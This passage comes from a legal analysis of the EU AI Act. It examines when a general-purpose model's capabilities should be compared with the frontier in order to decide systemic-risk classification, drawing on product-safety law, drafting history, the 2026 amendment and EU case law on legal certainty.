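Article 52(2) allows a provider to argue that a model presents no systemic risks "although it meets that requirement", where the requirement is that the model has high-impact capabilities. Read literally, this means the provider concedes the capabilities and disputes only the risks. A rebuttal would then not involve comparing the model with the frontier, and the date of that comparison would matter much less in practice. The guidelines also allow a provider to argue that the model lacks those capabilities, which it can support with actual or forecast benchmark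 results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

If the Commission accepts the argument, the guidelines require the provider to notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. For example, Model B's provider forecast a score of 60 against a frontier of 65, so its rebuttal succeeded. An update later raised the score to 75, which is surely a substantial change, so the provider notified again. By then the frontier was 90. B stays outside the class if its new score is compared with the current frontier, but enters it if the frontier remains at 65. The notification reading is therefore less of a one-time test than it first appears, because a second notification may change both the model's score and the frontier it is compared with.

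The Act clearly allows a model's status to change if the Commission designated it. Under Article 52(5), the provider can ask the Commission to reassess whether the model "can still be considered to present systemic risks". The provider must wait at least six months after the designation and give reasons that have arisen since then. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

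### Duties over the whole lifecycle

The duties of Article 55 continue after a model's release. Under Recital 114, providers should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks" and take measures along the model's whole lifecycle. Recital 115 extends cybersecurity protection over the same period, where appropriate. In the guidelines, the lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and covers development, market availability and use.

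Providers' duties can be continuous even if a model is classified only once. A person becomes a parent once and then has duties for many years. Other duties depend on a continuing test, as when a company must publish a report only for as long as it has more than 500 employees. Article 55 applies to providers of systemic-risk models but doesn't specify how long a model remains one.

If anything, the lifecycle language slightly favours the placement reading. Under the literal continuous reading, Model A left the class after about seven weeks, although people might go on using it for years. Recital 114's reference to the entire lifecycle would be an odd way to describe duties that usually lasted a small fraction of it. A defender of the continuous reading could reply that the duties apply throughout the lifecycle provided the model stays in the class. That is grammatically possible, and more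 plausible if "match" allows a wide enough margin for models to remain in the class for a year or more.

The duties that come before release create a different problem for the placement reading. Recital 114 calls for evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's first placing on the market, and Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development. A provider that learns only on release day that its model belongs to the class is too late to carry out these duties. Placement could still be the date of the comparison, since a toy maker also tests a toy before the day on which the law judges it. But the toy maker knows the standard in advance, while the provider of a borderline model would have to forecast where the frontier will be on its release day, which depends on what its competitors release in the meantime. The notification reading avoids this difficulty because the provider can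 look up the frontier on the day it notifies and has to predict only its own model's capability.

Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". A provider that still has these duties in 2027 should therefore test a 2025 model with 2027 methods. The drafters were evidently willing to impose a standard that changes after release. That standard concerns testing methods, though, and better methods improve the evidence about what the model can do without determining which other models to compare it with.

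### Annex XIII and the separate modalities

When the Commission considers designating a model, it must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion covers the model's modalities (the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text or images), including "the state of the art thresholds for determining high-impact capabilities for each modality". The annex doesn't set any such thresholds, and the only figure in Article 51 is the compute threshold, which is the same for every modality.

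Because the Commission can designate a model long after its release, "state of the art" most naturally means the frontier on the day of the decision. Another criterion also depends on events after release. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A company with many existing customers might reach that number on release day, but a new company would probably need months.

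An opponent of the continuous reading can object that thresholds exist only when somebody sets them, and the Commission updates the annex by delegated act under Article 52(4), so the movement might come in steps here too. A more basic limitation is that designation requires a Commission decision, which has a date. Models that enter the class directly through their capabilities under Article 51(1)(a) need no decision, so the annex offers only an analogy for dating the comparison in their case.

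If the reference to each modality means that each has its own frontier, a model that falls behind in one may remain among the best in another. The annex mentions biological sequences as a specific type of input and output. A general-purpose model that was unusually good with such sequences might keep its lead there for years after newer models had overtaken it at writing and programming. Under the continuous reading, repeated comparison would therefore not necessarily remove it from the class quickly.

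### The day of placement in product-safety law

EU product-safety law normally requires a product to meet the rules in force when the manufacturer or importer first supplies it in the EU. The Commission's handbook, the *Blue Guide* (2022), calls this moment of placing on the market "the most decisive point in time" for applying product rules. Distributors can keep selling a product that complied at that point even if the rules or technical standards later change, unless the legislation provides otherwise.

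The AI Act takes its definitions of "placing on the market" and "making available on the market" almost word for word from this body of law, and its transition rule for older models also uses the placement date. The *Blue Guide* predates the Act and doesn't cover it directly, but says its explanations may be relevant to other EU laws that rely on the same definitions. An interpreter could therefore reasonably start by assuming that a model is judged when it is placed on the market. This may be the best argument for the placement reading outside the definition itself.

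In product law, placement refers to each individual product, not to a type. *The Blue Guide* (Deli-Vidács, 2024), a presentation from the Commission's department for the internal market, explains that a company can place each individual product on the EU market only once. Suppose a manufacturer sells the same type of washing machine from 2023 to 2027, and new requirements apply from 2025. A machine it places on the market in 2024 remains lawful, but an identical one it places on the market in 2026 has to meet the new requirements.

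It isn't obvious what the equivalent of an individual washing machine is when the product is an AI model. If every download counted as a separate product, each copy would be compared with the most advanced models on the day it was downloaded. Judging capabilities at placement would then be close to judging them continuously, except that a copy downloaded in March could have high-impact capabilities while an identical copy downloaded in September did not. Article 3(9) appears to avoid this absurd result, because it refers to the first making available of "a general-purpose AI model", which suggests the model as a whole. But that reading weakens the analogy with product law. A type of washing machine that stays on sale has to meet new requirements, whereas a model placed on the market in 2025 would still be compared with the most advanced models at the time of its placement, even for later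 customers.

Updates are harder still, because product law presupposes that manufacturing is over when a product is placed on the market. If somebody substantially changes the product later, it can count as a new one. The *Blue Guide* sets three conditions for this to happen with a software update: the update changes the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the initial risk assessment didn't foresee; it changes the hazard or raises the risk; and someone makes the updated product available. The Commission's guidelines on models instead treat a provider's own updates as part of the same model's lifecycle.

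Combining a strict placement test with a single lifecycle can leave the strongest model in the world without high-impact capabilities as the Act defines them. Suppose the update had raised Model B's score from 60 to 92, when the frontier was 90. Under the product-law approach, B might be a new product with a new placement date, and it would enter the class. Under the guidelines' approach to updates, B is still the same model, so the only comparison that counts is the one from its placement day, 60 against 68. The compute presumption or a designation might still bring B into the class, but both bypass the test. Anyone who adopts the placement reading should therefore either accept the mixed case or treat a large enough update as a new model.

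The reason for fixing the date also differs between product law and the AI Act. In product law, a fixed date mostly protects companies from requirements that become stricter after they have sold the product. Under the AI Act, a fixed frontier keeps a leading model's provider under the heavier duties for longer. The fixed date would mainly protect providers whose models fell short of the frontier at release and improved later.

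Manufacturers give up physical control of ordinary products, such as washing machines, when they sell them. A company that offers a model through an API keeps it on its own servers and can test, change or withdraw it at any time. Downloadable models are closer to ordinary products, since the provider can't alter copies already in circulation. If physical control were the reason for judging a product at placement, it would justify a fixed date for downloadable models more readily than for hosted ones. The definition of high-impact capabilities doesn't distinguish between the two.

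## What the purpose and drafting history support

The law's aims may help with what the articles leave open. EU courts sometimes consult earlier drafts too, usually as supporting evidence.

### What the class is for

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale through products built on a model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The legislators singled out strong models because systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities" (Recital 111) and increase with capabilities (Recital 110). Early notification gives the Commission time to prepare before a model reaches the public (Recital 112).

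The heavier duties are therefore meant to limit large-scale harm from very capable models. It is less clear why the legislators identified those models by comparing them with one another. Perhaps being ahead matters in itself, because a model that can do something new creates problems nobody has prepared for. That explanation favours a frontier that moves. Or perhaps the most advanced models of 2023 were the ones that worried people, and the comparison was a convenient way to identify them, which favours keeping a model in the class for as long as it can do serious harm.

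The Act's general aims don't settle the question. The European Parliament and Council restated them in the 2026 amendment as promoting the uptake of AI and supporting innovation while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. An interpreter could cite innovation to argue that older models should leave the class, or protection to argue that they should stay.

### Why older models might leave the class

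The case for the continuous reading begins with the fact that little is known about the consequences when a model becomes the first to do something. The presidency of the Council (the institution in which national governments negotiate EU laws) reasoned similarly during the negotiations. In its note of 17 October 2023, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023), it called for heightened attention to models with capabilities "not yet fully understood". Two years after a model's release, researchers have had time to study it, so scrutiny should move on to newer models.

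Novelty does not fit the comparison in Article 3(64) well, though, because understanding grows with the time people spend studying a model, whereas the model's distance from the frontier depends on what its competitors release. In the invented example, Model A fell behind the leader after about seven weeks, when researchers would barely have begun testing it. If no competitor had released anything for three years, A would have stayed at the frontier long after researchers knew it well. Better understanding can also be a reason for more precautions. If testers found after a year that a model can help people break into hospital networks, that would be a reason to keep its provider under the duty to mitigate risks.

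Society also adapts to new capabilities. Once models can write convincing fraudulent emails, banks can change how they verify payments, so the next model with the same skill does less damage. The Commission's question-and-answer page mentions adaptation as a reason for the class to change over time. The underlying argument is about marginal harm, meaning the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. A criminal who can use a model that scores 90 gains little from one that scores 70, so controlling the weaker model would not prevent much harm.

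This is probably the best purposive argument for a moving frontier, but it assumes that the stronger model is at least as useful to the criminal. The provider of the stronger model has to assess and mitigate its risks, and may well block the criminal's requests. If the provider of the older model no longer has those duties, it can drop its safeguards, which may make the older model more useful to the criminal. The marginal harm of an old model therefore depends partly on whether the law still requires precautions for it.

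Proportionality, a general principle of EU law, requires that a duty go no further than necessary to achieve its aim. Under the placement reading, a company with fifteen ageing models might have to keep assessing all of them, even though its staff could probably do more good by testing the newest. But a provider can presumably do less for a well-understood model with few users than for a new one, and it can withdraw a model it no longer wants to maintain (although users keep any copies they have downloaded). Proportionality therefore seems a better argument for reducing the duties as a model ages than for ending them as soon as a rival model overtakes it.

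### Why they might stay

A model does not become safer when someone releases a better one. If it could help an amateur attack a power grid before a competitor's launch, it can still do so afterward. A model's use may also grow after its own release, because companies need time to build products on it and may keep a working product on the model they first chose. Article 3(65) mentions reach, and a model may have its widest reach when it is no longer among the most capable.

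Oddly, the continuous reading would also mean that a company could remove its leading model from the class by releasing a much stronger one. The heavier duties would then apply to the new model and not the old one, even if the old one still had more users.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, criticise the Act for much the same reason. They describe a "moving target problem", in which earlier frontier models lose their classification when new ones are released, even though the earlier models' risks and uses haven't changed. They add that if progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models count as the most advanced. Their examples of harm from less advanced technology include image models used to create fake nudes and legacy banking AI that keeps failing.

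Hacker and colleagues are criticising the law here, not choosing between readings of it. They assume that a model's status changes with the frontier and don't discuss whether it could be fixed at placement. A supporter of the placement reading can use their criticism by adding that a court should avoid a perverse result when the wording allows another.

The placement reading also fits the law's purpose imperfectly. Suppose a company releases Model C eighteen months after A, with a score of 75 against a frontier of 90. C is outside the class, while A, with a score of 70, is still in it. If A needs precautions because of what it can do, C needs them at least as much, and the only relevant difference between them is that C is newer. The argument from unchanged danger supports keeping A in the class, but it equally supports bringing C in. C stays outside under the placement reading, and also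 in the mixed case unless an update raises its score to 90.

### Danger as an absolute level

If danger is what counts, the natural test is an absolute one, namely whether the model can do things that make large-scale harm likely, whatever other models can do. That test would treat A and C alike, and in a given year no model might meet it, or fifty might. Article 3(64) doesn't set an absolute threshold on any reading, because it always compares a model with other models, and the best models at a given time may all be fairly harmless or all well past the point of danger.

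The entry-into-force reading comes closest, since its threshold never moves. With the frontier of August 2024 at 50, both A and C stay in the class permanently. But 50 was only the best score that summer, and nobody chose it as the point at which danger begins. A threshold fixed there also leaves no room for adaptation. In ten years, a cheap model running on a phone might exceed the best models of 2024, and its provider would have duties that the legislators designed for a few leading companies.

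The Commission can also introduce an absolute element by favouring tests of dangerous skills over tests of general ability, since Recital 111 calls for benchmarks that strongly predict a model's capabilities and "associated systemic risk". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook from July 2025, already offers a list of such skills. According to Hacker and colleagues, it specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. But the choice of tests only determines how to measure capability. The threshold would still be the score of the most advanced models unless the legislators rewrote the definition.

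### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

Read straightforwardly, Article 51 classifies any model with high-impact capabilities as a model with systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues argue instead that these capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, and that a model must also exhibit systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they point out, a leading model with near-perfect guardrails would count as systemically risky merely because it was advanced.

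Much of the text contradicts Hacker and colleagues' view that high-impact capabilities alone don't establish systemic risk. Article 51(1) lists these capabilities as a sufficient condition, and Recital 111 is more explicit that a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities". Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that Article 51(1) seems to make capability enough, but rely on the purpose and structure of the rules. The rebuttal in Article 52(2) supports their view because it also separates capability from risk. A compromise would be that high-impact capabilities are enough unless the provider proves that the risk is absent.

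If Hacker and colleagues are right, classification depends on two conditions:

**S(M, t) = H(M) and R(M, t)**

S is true if M belongs to the class on day t. H is true if M passes the capability comparison on whatever date the definition requires. R is true if M presents a systemic risk on day t.

The extra condition helps the placement reading more than the continuous one. Under the placement reading, H remains true for a model that was at the frontier when it was released, but its provider can use R to get it out of the class once it has become harmless, perhaps because nobody uses it any more. This answers the complaint that the placement reading keeps obsolete models in the class. Under the continuous reading, H becomes false when rivals pull ahead, and because both conditions have to hold, M leaves the class even if R is still true. The complaint about dangerous older models therefore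 remains.

Article 3(65) complicates this by requiring the risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider three meanings of the word. If it means that the whole category of risk must be absent from weaker models, many risks don't qualify, because older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation. If it means only that the relevant capability must be present in the most advanced models, far more risks qualify, because even ordinary text generation is enough. Hacker and colleagues settle, somewhat reluctantly, on a middle view, under which the level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones.

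On that middle view, R contains its own comparison, with the models below M. Suppose ordinary models scored 45 when A's provider released it and score 72 eighteen months later. If the comparison uses the later models, A's risks are no longer specific to high-impact capabilities, because any ordinary model poses them too. Article 3(65) doesn't specify a date for this comparison either, so someone could accept the placement reading of Article 3(64) and still let A leave the class once ordinary models had caught up with it. A would leave later than under the continuous reading, which removes it as soon as the leader passes 70.

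Hacker and colleagues would prefer legislators to define systemic risk by the harm involved and to state separately which models Article 55 covers, using explicit limits such as training compute, a benchmark score, company size or release after a specified date. With a release-date limit, providers would know which models the duties cover, but the limit wouldn't by itself set the date for comparing a model with the frontier.

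### How the definition took shape in 2023

The Council and the Parliament each added rules on general-purpose AI to the Commission's April 2021 proposal. Article 28b of the Parliament's June 2023 version imposed duties on foundation models, as general-purpose models were then usually called, regardless of risk category, as described in Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* Because this version had no upper tier, the Parliament did not need to compare models or decide when to compare them.

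In its October note, the presidency of the Council of the European Union suggested an upper tier of "very capable" foundation models, whose capabilities "go beyond the current state-of-the-art". This standard did include a time word, "current". A model can go beyond the current state of the art only until it becomes part of it, so the phrase suits a judgment made around the time of release. The proposed duties are consistent with that reading. Outside testers would examine the model before it went on the market or when its provider retrained it, and regular compliance checks would follow. But "current" is only weak evidence, because the presidency was describing possible areas of agreement and had not yet drafted any articles on them.

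In the October note, the presidency also suggested setting the compute threshold at the level expected of the best-performing models of 2024 and 2025, to capture "the most advanced models of the future" when the Act entered into force. This is the nearest thing to a fixed date and the best historical support for the entry-into-force reading. However, the presidency was discussing the threshold, which it wanted officials to update when needed.

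When negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission met on 24 October, the Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules, and agreement on stricter duties for the most powerful models seemed close, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The label "high impact" was already in use, but its criteria had yet to be defined, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023). On 7 November the presidency proposed adversarial testing for "high-impact" models, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). Three days later the talks stalled because Germany, France and Italy refused tighter rules for foundation models (Bareis, 2023). Another meeting on 27 November ended without progress, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking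 for solutions to break deadlock*.

The next day, the presidency circulated a compromise text in a note by the Council of the European Union (2023) with the same title as the October one. The text defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models, the same wording as in Article 3(64). The phrase therefore seems to have entered the definition between 17 October and 28 November 2023. During those six weeks, governments were still arguing about whether to have binding rules for these models, which may be why nobody specified when the comparison should be made.

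The November text did mention time, in a neighbouring definition that the Act no longer contains. It described systemic-risk models as having high-impact capabilities because their outputs "may not be known and understood at the moment of its development and release". That gives some support to judging a model when it is new, although the phrase concerns what people know about the model at that moment and doesn't mention the frontier. The legislators may have dropped the definition because they rejected its reasoning, or only because Article 51 made it redundant.

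The presidency also changed the rebuttal in a way that supports Hacker and colleagues. In October, a provider could avoid the upper tier by showing that its model was not very capable despite its training compute. By late November, the provider had to show that the model exceptionally presented no systemic risks although it met the requirements, which is essentially the wording of Article 52(2). The presidency apparently no longer equated capability with risk.

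### From the November text to the Act

The negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023. The Act kept the November definition of high-impact capabilities, but many of the rules around it changed.

| Rule | Text of 28 November 2023 | Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Compute presumption | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU | A separate route into the class | One criterion for designation |
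| Notification | Within two weeks of meeting the requirements | Also within two weeks of learning that the model will meet them |
| Changing the thresholds | In light of technological developments | When necessary "to reflect the state of the art" |
| Reassessing designated models | No procedure | At the provider's request, after six months |
| Date of the comparison | None | None |

The legislators lowered the compute threshold tenfold without changing the definition, which makes it hard to argue that they meant the definition to refer to one particular level of capability. This counts a little against the entry-into-force reading, as does the added reference to the state of the art.

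The change to the rule on business users affects older models more. Under the November text, a model with enough business users would normally have been in the class, with its heavier duties, however far behind the frontier it had fallen. The continuous reading would therefore have done little harm to the law's purpose. Under the Act, if the continuous reading is right, a popular model that falls behind stays in the class only if the Commission designates it.

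Recital 111 still mentions reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, apparently a leftover from the earlier scheme. The legislators may have decided that popularity alone shouldn't keep a model in the class. Or they may have assumed that a model would stay in the class once it had entered, which would make a separate rule for popular older models unnecessary.

The November text also weakens the notification reading. Under that text, providers had to notify the Commission only after their model had met the requirements, so the definition probably wasn't written with a forecast made during training in mind.

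The reassessment procedure shows that the negotiators considered how a model might leave the class, but they provided it only for models the Commission had designated. A supporter of the placement reading can argue that this limit was deliberate. But designation is an individual decision against a company, and legislators often let companies ask for a review of such decisions. The negotiators may have included the procedure for that reason, rather than to account for changes in the frontier.

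The drafts deserve limited weight because the presidency's notes were restricted negotiating papers for national governments, and the Parliament never adopted them. They are good evidence of what the presidency proposed but much weaker evidence of what the Parliament and the Council intended.

### The 2026 amendment

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council left the rules on systemic-risk models unchanged but restated the Commission's power to change the thresholds and designation criteria. The power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can revoke it at any time.

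The legislators had heard complaints about the threshold. In November 2025, CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, objected that the Commission's proposal missed a chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025). The legislators' decision to leave it unchanged was therefore probably informed. But they may not have thought 10^25 was the right number, since the Commission can change it without an amendment to the Act.

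There is no similar sign that anyone raised the date of the comparison. In March 2026, the Council's General Secretariat circulated comments from 21 member states on a draft of the amendment. Seven made general remarks, mainly about deadlines, guidance and a proposed ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. None of these remarks mentioned high-impact capabilities or the compute threshold. They are not a complete record of what governments wanted. Germany, for example, referred to an October 2025 position paper and to earlier written comments.

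The remarks also suggest that governments may have left the definition alone because it was difficult and reopening it could have delayed the amendment, whatever they thought it meant. Denmark wanted extending deadlines to remain the main objective, and Finland opposed additions that could slow the amendment down.

The legislators did settle one question about dates. High-risk AI systems already on the market when the rules for them begin to apply have a grace period, and Recital 39 of the amendment clarifies that it also covers later copies of the same system, as long as the first unit of that type and model reached the EU market before then. A significant change to the design ends the exemption.

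A supporter of the placement reading could cite this recital as a sign of how the legislators think about products that stay on sale for years. The rule on design changes also partly resembles the mixed case, in which an update can bring a model into the class. An opponent could reply that the legislators evidently know how to choose a placement date and didn't choose one for the frontier. Neither argument is strong, because the recital concerns when new rules apply to products already on the market, and the provision it explains already contained a date.

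Legislative silence is good evidence of approval when lawmakers know of an established interpretation and leave it in place, but nothing in the amendment shows that the legislators considered what the Commission's guidelines imply about the date. Europeans also elected a new Parliament in June 2024, after the previous one had passed the Act, so the new Parliament's silence in 2026 is poor evidence of what its predecessor meant.

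## Legal certainty and how other EU laws date a moving standard

The wording, the surrounding articles and the drafts do not settle when high-impact capabilities are to be judged. An interpreter can also ask which reading lets providers know what the law requires of them. This is a legal question as well as a practical one because legal certainty is a general principle of EU law. The principle matters most where an authority can impose fines.

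### Clear rules and foreseeable fines

In *Intertanko v Secretary of State for Transport* (2008), the Court of Justice of the European Union heard a challenge to a directive on pollution from ships. The directive required member states to punish discharges committed through "serious negligence" but didn't define the term, and shipping organisations argued that nobody could tell how strict the rule was. The Court agreed with the principle that EU rules must be clear and precise, so that people can find out "unequivocally what their rights and obligations are" and act accordingly. The Court also said that a law that punishes people must define the offence clearly, though people may need the courts' interpretation to understand the definition.

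The Court upheld the directive anyway, reasoning that negligence covers an endless variety of situations, which no legislator could list in advance. Every member state's law already used the concept, and each state still had to write the directive into national law, which would define the offence. The Court also defined the concept itself as a patent breach of a duty of care that the person could have met, given their knowledge and abilities.

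Only part of that reasoning applies to the AI Act. Nobody could have listed in 2024 what the best models of 2027 could do, so some vagueness in "the most advanced" models was unavoidable. But no national legal system has a settled concept of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The Act is also a regulation, which applies directly, so no national parliament will supply the missing date. The Court could still do so itself, as it supplied the definition in *Intertanko*.

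In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the Court explained how much legal uncertainty a company must accept. AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy, organised meetings and collected sales data for two cartels of chemical producers, and the Commission imposed two fines of €174,000 on it. The firm objected that it didn't sell chemicals and that, at the time, no EU court had ruled on a consultancy in its position. The Court upheld the fines. It held that how foreseeable a law must be depends on its content, its field, and the number and status of the people it addresses. Professionals are expected to take particular care and to get legal advice if necessary. Courts can also clarify a rule case by case, as long as the result was reasonably foreseeable when the company acted.

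This weakens the argument that a model provider should escape a fine because Article 3(64) has no date. Providers of systemic-risk models are few, and most can afford good lawyers. A lawyer could tell them that a court might choose either the placement or the continuous reading, and that it is safest to comply with the stricter one. The Court in *AC-Treuhand* also relied on the Commission's past practice, including a 1980 decision against another consultancy. The Commission's guidelines on models could similarly make an interpretation more foreseeable, even though they don't bind providers.

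However, legal advice helps only with uncertainty about the law. AC-Treuhand knew what the cartels were doing but misjudged how the law applied to its own conduct. A provider might understand Article 3(64) perfectly and still not know how capable its competitors' models are.

Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing it documents or access to a model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

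Article 101 offers some protection against honest mistakes, because the infringement must be intentional or negligent. Competition law has the same condition. In *Deutsche Telekom AG v Commission* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2010), the Court held that a company meets this condition if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was anti-competitive, whether or not it realised that it was breaking the law. If the Court applies similar reasoning to the AI Act, a provider's mistake about the correct date probably would not be a defence, but a reasonable mistake about a rival's capabilities might be.

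The Commission could also account for the uncertainty when setting a fine. It imposed only a symbolic fine on AC-Treuhand in an earlier cartel case, and Article 101 of the AI Act requires it to consider the gravity and duration of an infringement and to respect proportionality. A lower fine would soften the consequences of the missing date, but the date itself would remain unclear.

### Depending on what competitors do

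Under the continuous reading, a model's status can change when a competitor releases a new model anywhere in the world. Its provider would have to follow every competitor's releases and compare results that may come from different tests or may not be published. A critic can reasonably ask how a provider would know its obligations under such a rule.

*Deutsche Telekom* supports this objection well. The company sold telephone services to households and access to its telephone lines to rivals. The Commission fined it €12.6 million because the gap between its wholesale and retail prices was too small for an equally efficient rival to cover the cost of serving households. The Court approved a test based on Deutsche Telekom's own costs, partly for legal certainty, because a dominant company knows its own costs but generally not its competitors'. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before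 it rules, had noted that a test based on a "reasonably efficient competitor" could conflict with legal certainty, according to Mondaq's *ECJ Advocate General Seeks to Affirm Judgment in Margin Squeeze Case*.

In the AI Act's comparison, C(M, t1) resembles a company's own costs, since the provider can measure it. F(t2) depends on other companies.

Four months later, the Court set limits on its preference for a company's own data in *TeliaSonera Sverige* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2011), where the Swedish competition authority had accused another telephone company of the same kind of abuse. The Court again generally favoured a test based on the dominant company's own costs, but it accepted that competitors' costs could count in some circumstances, as Jones Day's *EU Court of Justice Provides Guidance on Abusive Margin Squeezes* (2011) explains. The Court also required a comparison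 with the prices that competitors charged consumers over the same period.

The objection to the continuous reading is much weaker if the frontier consists only of published capabilities, as the word "recorded" suggests. A company can look up published test results far more easily than results that a laboratory keeps to itself, just as it can look up its competitors' retail prices more easily than their costs.

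Providers also have to follow competitors' releases under the placement and notification readings, and only the entry-into-force reading spares them this. The continuous reading differs from the others in requiring repeated comparisons, so the objection depends on how that repetition can affect a provider that has changed nothing.

### Why passing time only removes models

Suppose M doesn't change after its release, so its capability stays at a constant level c, and suppose the frontier never falls. M's margin over the frontier on day t is:

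**D(t) = c − F(t)**

Under the continuous reading, M is in the class on day t if D(t) ≥ 0. Take any two days after release, with s earlier than t. The frontier never falls, so F(t) ≥ F(s), and therefore:

**D(t) = c − F(t) ≤ c − F(s) = D(s)**

The margin can shrink but never grow. If M is outside the class on day s, then D(s) is negative, so D(t) is negative on every later day t and M stays outside. M is therefore either never in the class or in it for a single unbroken period that starts on release day.

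If M is in the class on some later day t, then c ≥ F(t) ≥ F(p), so M also passed the test on the day of placement. Under these assumptions, the continuous reading imposes no duty that the placement reading doesn't also impose.

This answers most of the objection. A provider whose model falls short on release day no longer needs to track its competitors, and a provider whose model is in the class can stay compliant by continuing to perform its duties, whatever competitors launch. Deutsche Telekom would have been worse off under a test based on rivals' costs, because a change in those costs could have made its prices unlawful even if it had not changed them.

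It is still uncertain when the duties end. A provider might pay for several months of unnecessary evaluations because it can't tell whether a rival has overtaken its model. Or it might choose to stop and risk a fine for stopping too early. If the compute presumption covers the model, a cautious provider would wait for the Commission's agreement before stopping.

Companies that build on a model would also want to know when its provider's duties end. A hospital software company, for example, may rely on the provider to track serious incidents. Both companies could check the Commission's public list of systemic-risk models. The continuous reading would be much more workable if everyone could rely on the provider's duties lasting until the Commission removed the model from the list, but the Act doesn't give the list that effect.

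### When an older model can still enter the class

The proof assumes that M's capability stays the same and the frontier never falls, and both assumptions can fail.

Providers often improve their models. Between days s and t, the margin changes as follows:

**D(t) − D(s) = [C(M, t) − C(M, s)] − [F(t) − F(s)]**

A model outside the class enters it if its gain exceeds the frontier's by at least the original shortfall. In the invented example, Model B scored 60 at release against a frontier of 68, a shortfall of 8 points. Its provider later improved it by 15 points, to 75. If that update had arrived after three months, when the frontier had risen by less than 4 points, B would have entered the class. It would have left again less than three months later, once the frontier passed 75.

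A provider can't really claim that this is a surprise, because it decides when to release an update and can test the new version first, although it has to check the frontier again on the day of release. But such a short stay in the class seems rather pointless, since the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission and might need most of the remaining time to set up the required evaluations.

Better testing causes a different problem when it reveals that a model already exceeded the frontier at release. Suppose B scored 60 because the testers used poor prompts, but its true score at release was 72. The frontier was 68, so B's provider had been missing its duties since the first day without realising. If the provider tested B carefully, it can argue that it wasn't negligent, but it can no longer rely on the old score once it learns the true one.

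This also happens under the placement reading, and the effects last longer. If a researcher discovers the error a year after release, the placement reading puts B in the class permanently. Under the continuous reading, B left the class after a little over three months, when the frontier passed 72, so the discovery creates no new duties.

The frontier can fall if a leading model disappears from the comparison set. Suppose the leader scores 90, the next-best rival scores 80 and M scores 82. If the leader's provider withdraws its model, M enters the class although nobody has modified it. If the leader returns three weeks later, M leaves the class again. M's provider cannot prevent these changes or detect them by testing M, so the legal certainty objection is justified in this case.

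Reading "recorded" as a high-water mark would solve this problem, because withdrawn models would still count:

**F\*(t) = the maximum of F(s) over all days s up to t**

F\* can't fall, so the proof holds again for unchanged models. This reading has little linguistic support in the French, German and Spanish versions of the definition, but legal certainty is a separate reason to adopt it, at least for anyone who favours continuous comparison.

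A high-water mark doesn't help if officials change how they make the comparison. Counting ten models as the most advanced instead of five could lower the threshold. A new benchmark might also happen to favour an older model. Officials could avoid surprises by announcing such changes and applying them only from a later date.

Providers facing a fine would argue for different readings, depending on their models. The provider of a model that led at release but has since fallen behind would want the continuous reading. The provider of a model that started weak and improved quickly would want the placement reading, because only the score at release would count. Each could argue that it shouldn't be punished under an ambiguous law, but the Court can't accept both arguments without giving the definition two meanings. In *AC-Treuhand*, the Court considered whether a narrow reading would stop the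 prohibition from being fully effective, rather than simply choosing the interpretation most favourable to the company.

### The placement reading has its own uncertainties

The placement reading gives a lasting answer, but people may have to work it out years later. If the Commission and a provider disagree in 2029 about a model from 2026, they need to know where the frontier was on the day the model was placed on the market. By 2029, companies may have shut down the leading models of 2026, so nobody can test them again. The surviving scores may come from different versions of a benchmark, or from tests that allowed different amounts of time and different tools.

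Good records would reduce this problem. On the day it releases a model, a provider could save the leading models' published results, together with its own model's results on the same tests. But for models already on the market when the chapter began to apply in August 2025, the relevant day may be well before anyone had a reason to keep such records.

The continuous reading is easier to apply to the present than the placement reading, but it still requires reconstructing the past, at least in a dispute about a fine. Suppose the Commission accuses a provider of neglecting its duties from March to June 2027. The Commission has to establish that the model was in the class during those months, and the fine depends partly on how long the infringement lasted. It might therefore need to know where the frontier was throughout the four months, which is harder than establishing it for the single day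 that matters under the placement reading.

A more serious objection concerns equal treatment, another general principle of EU law, which requires the EU to treat comparable situations alike unless there is an objective reason not to. Under the placement reading, Model A stays in the class permanently, while another model that also scores 70, released a year later against a frontier of about 83, never enters it. Customers can then choose between two equally capable models, but only Model A's provider has to pay for systemic-risk evaluations.

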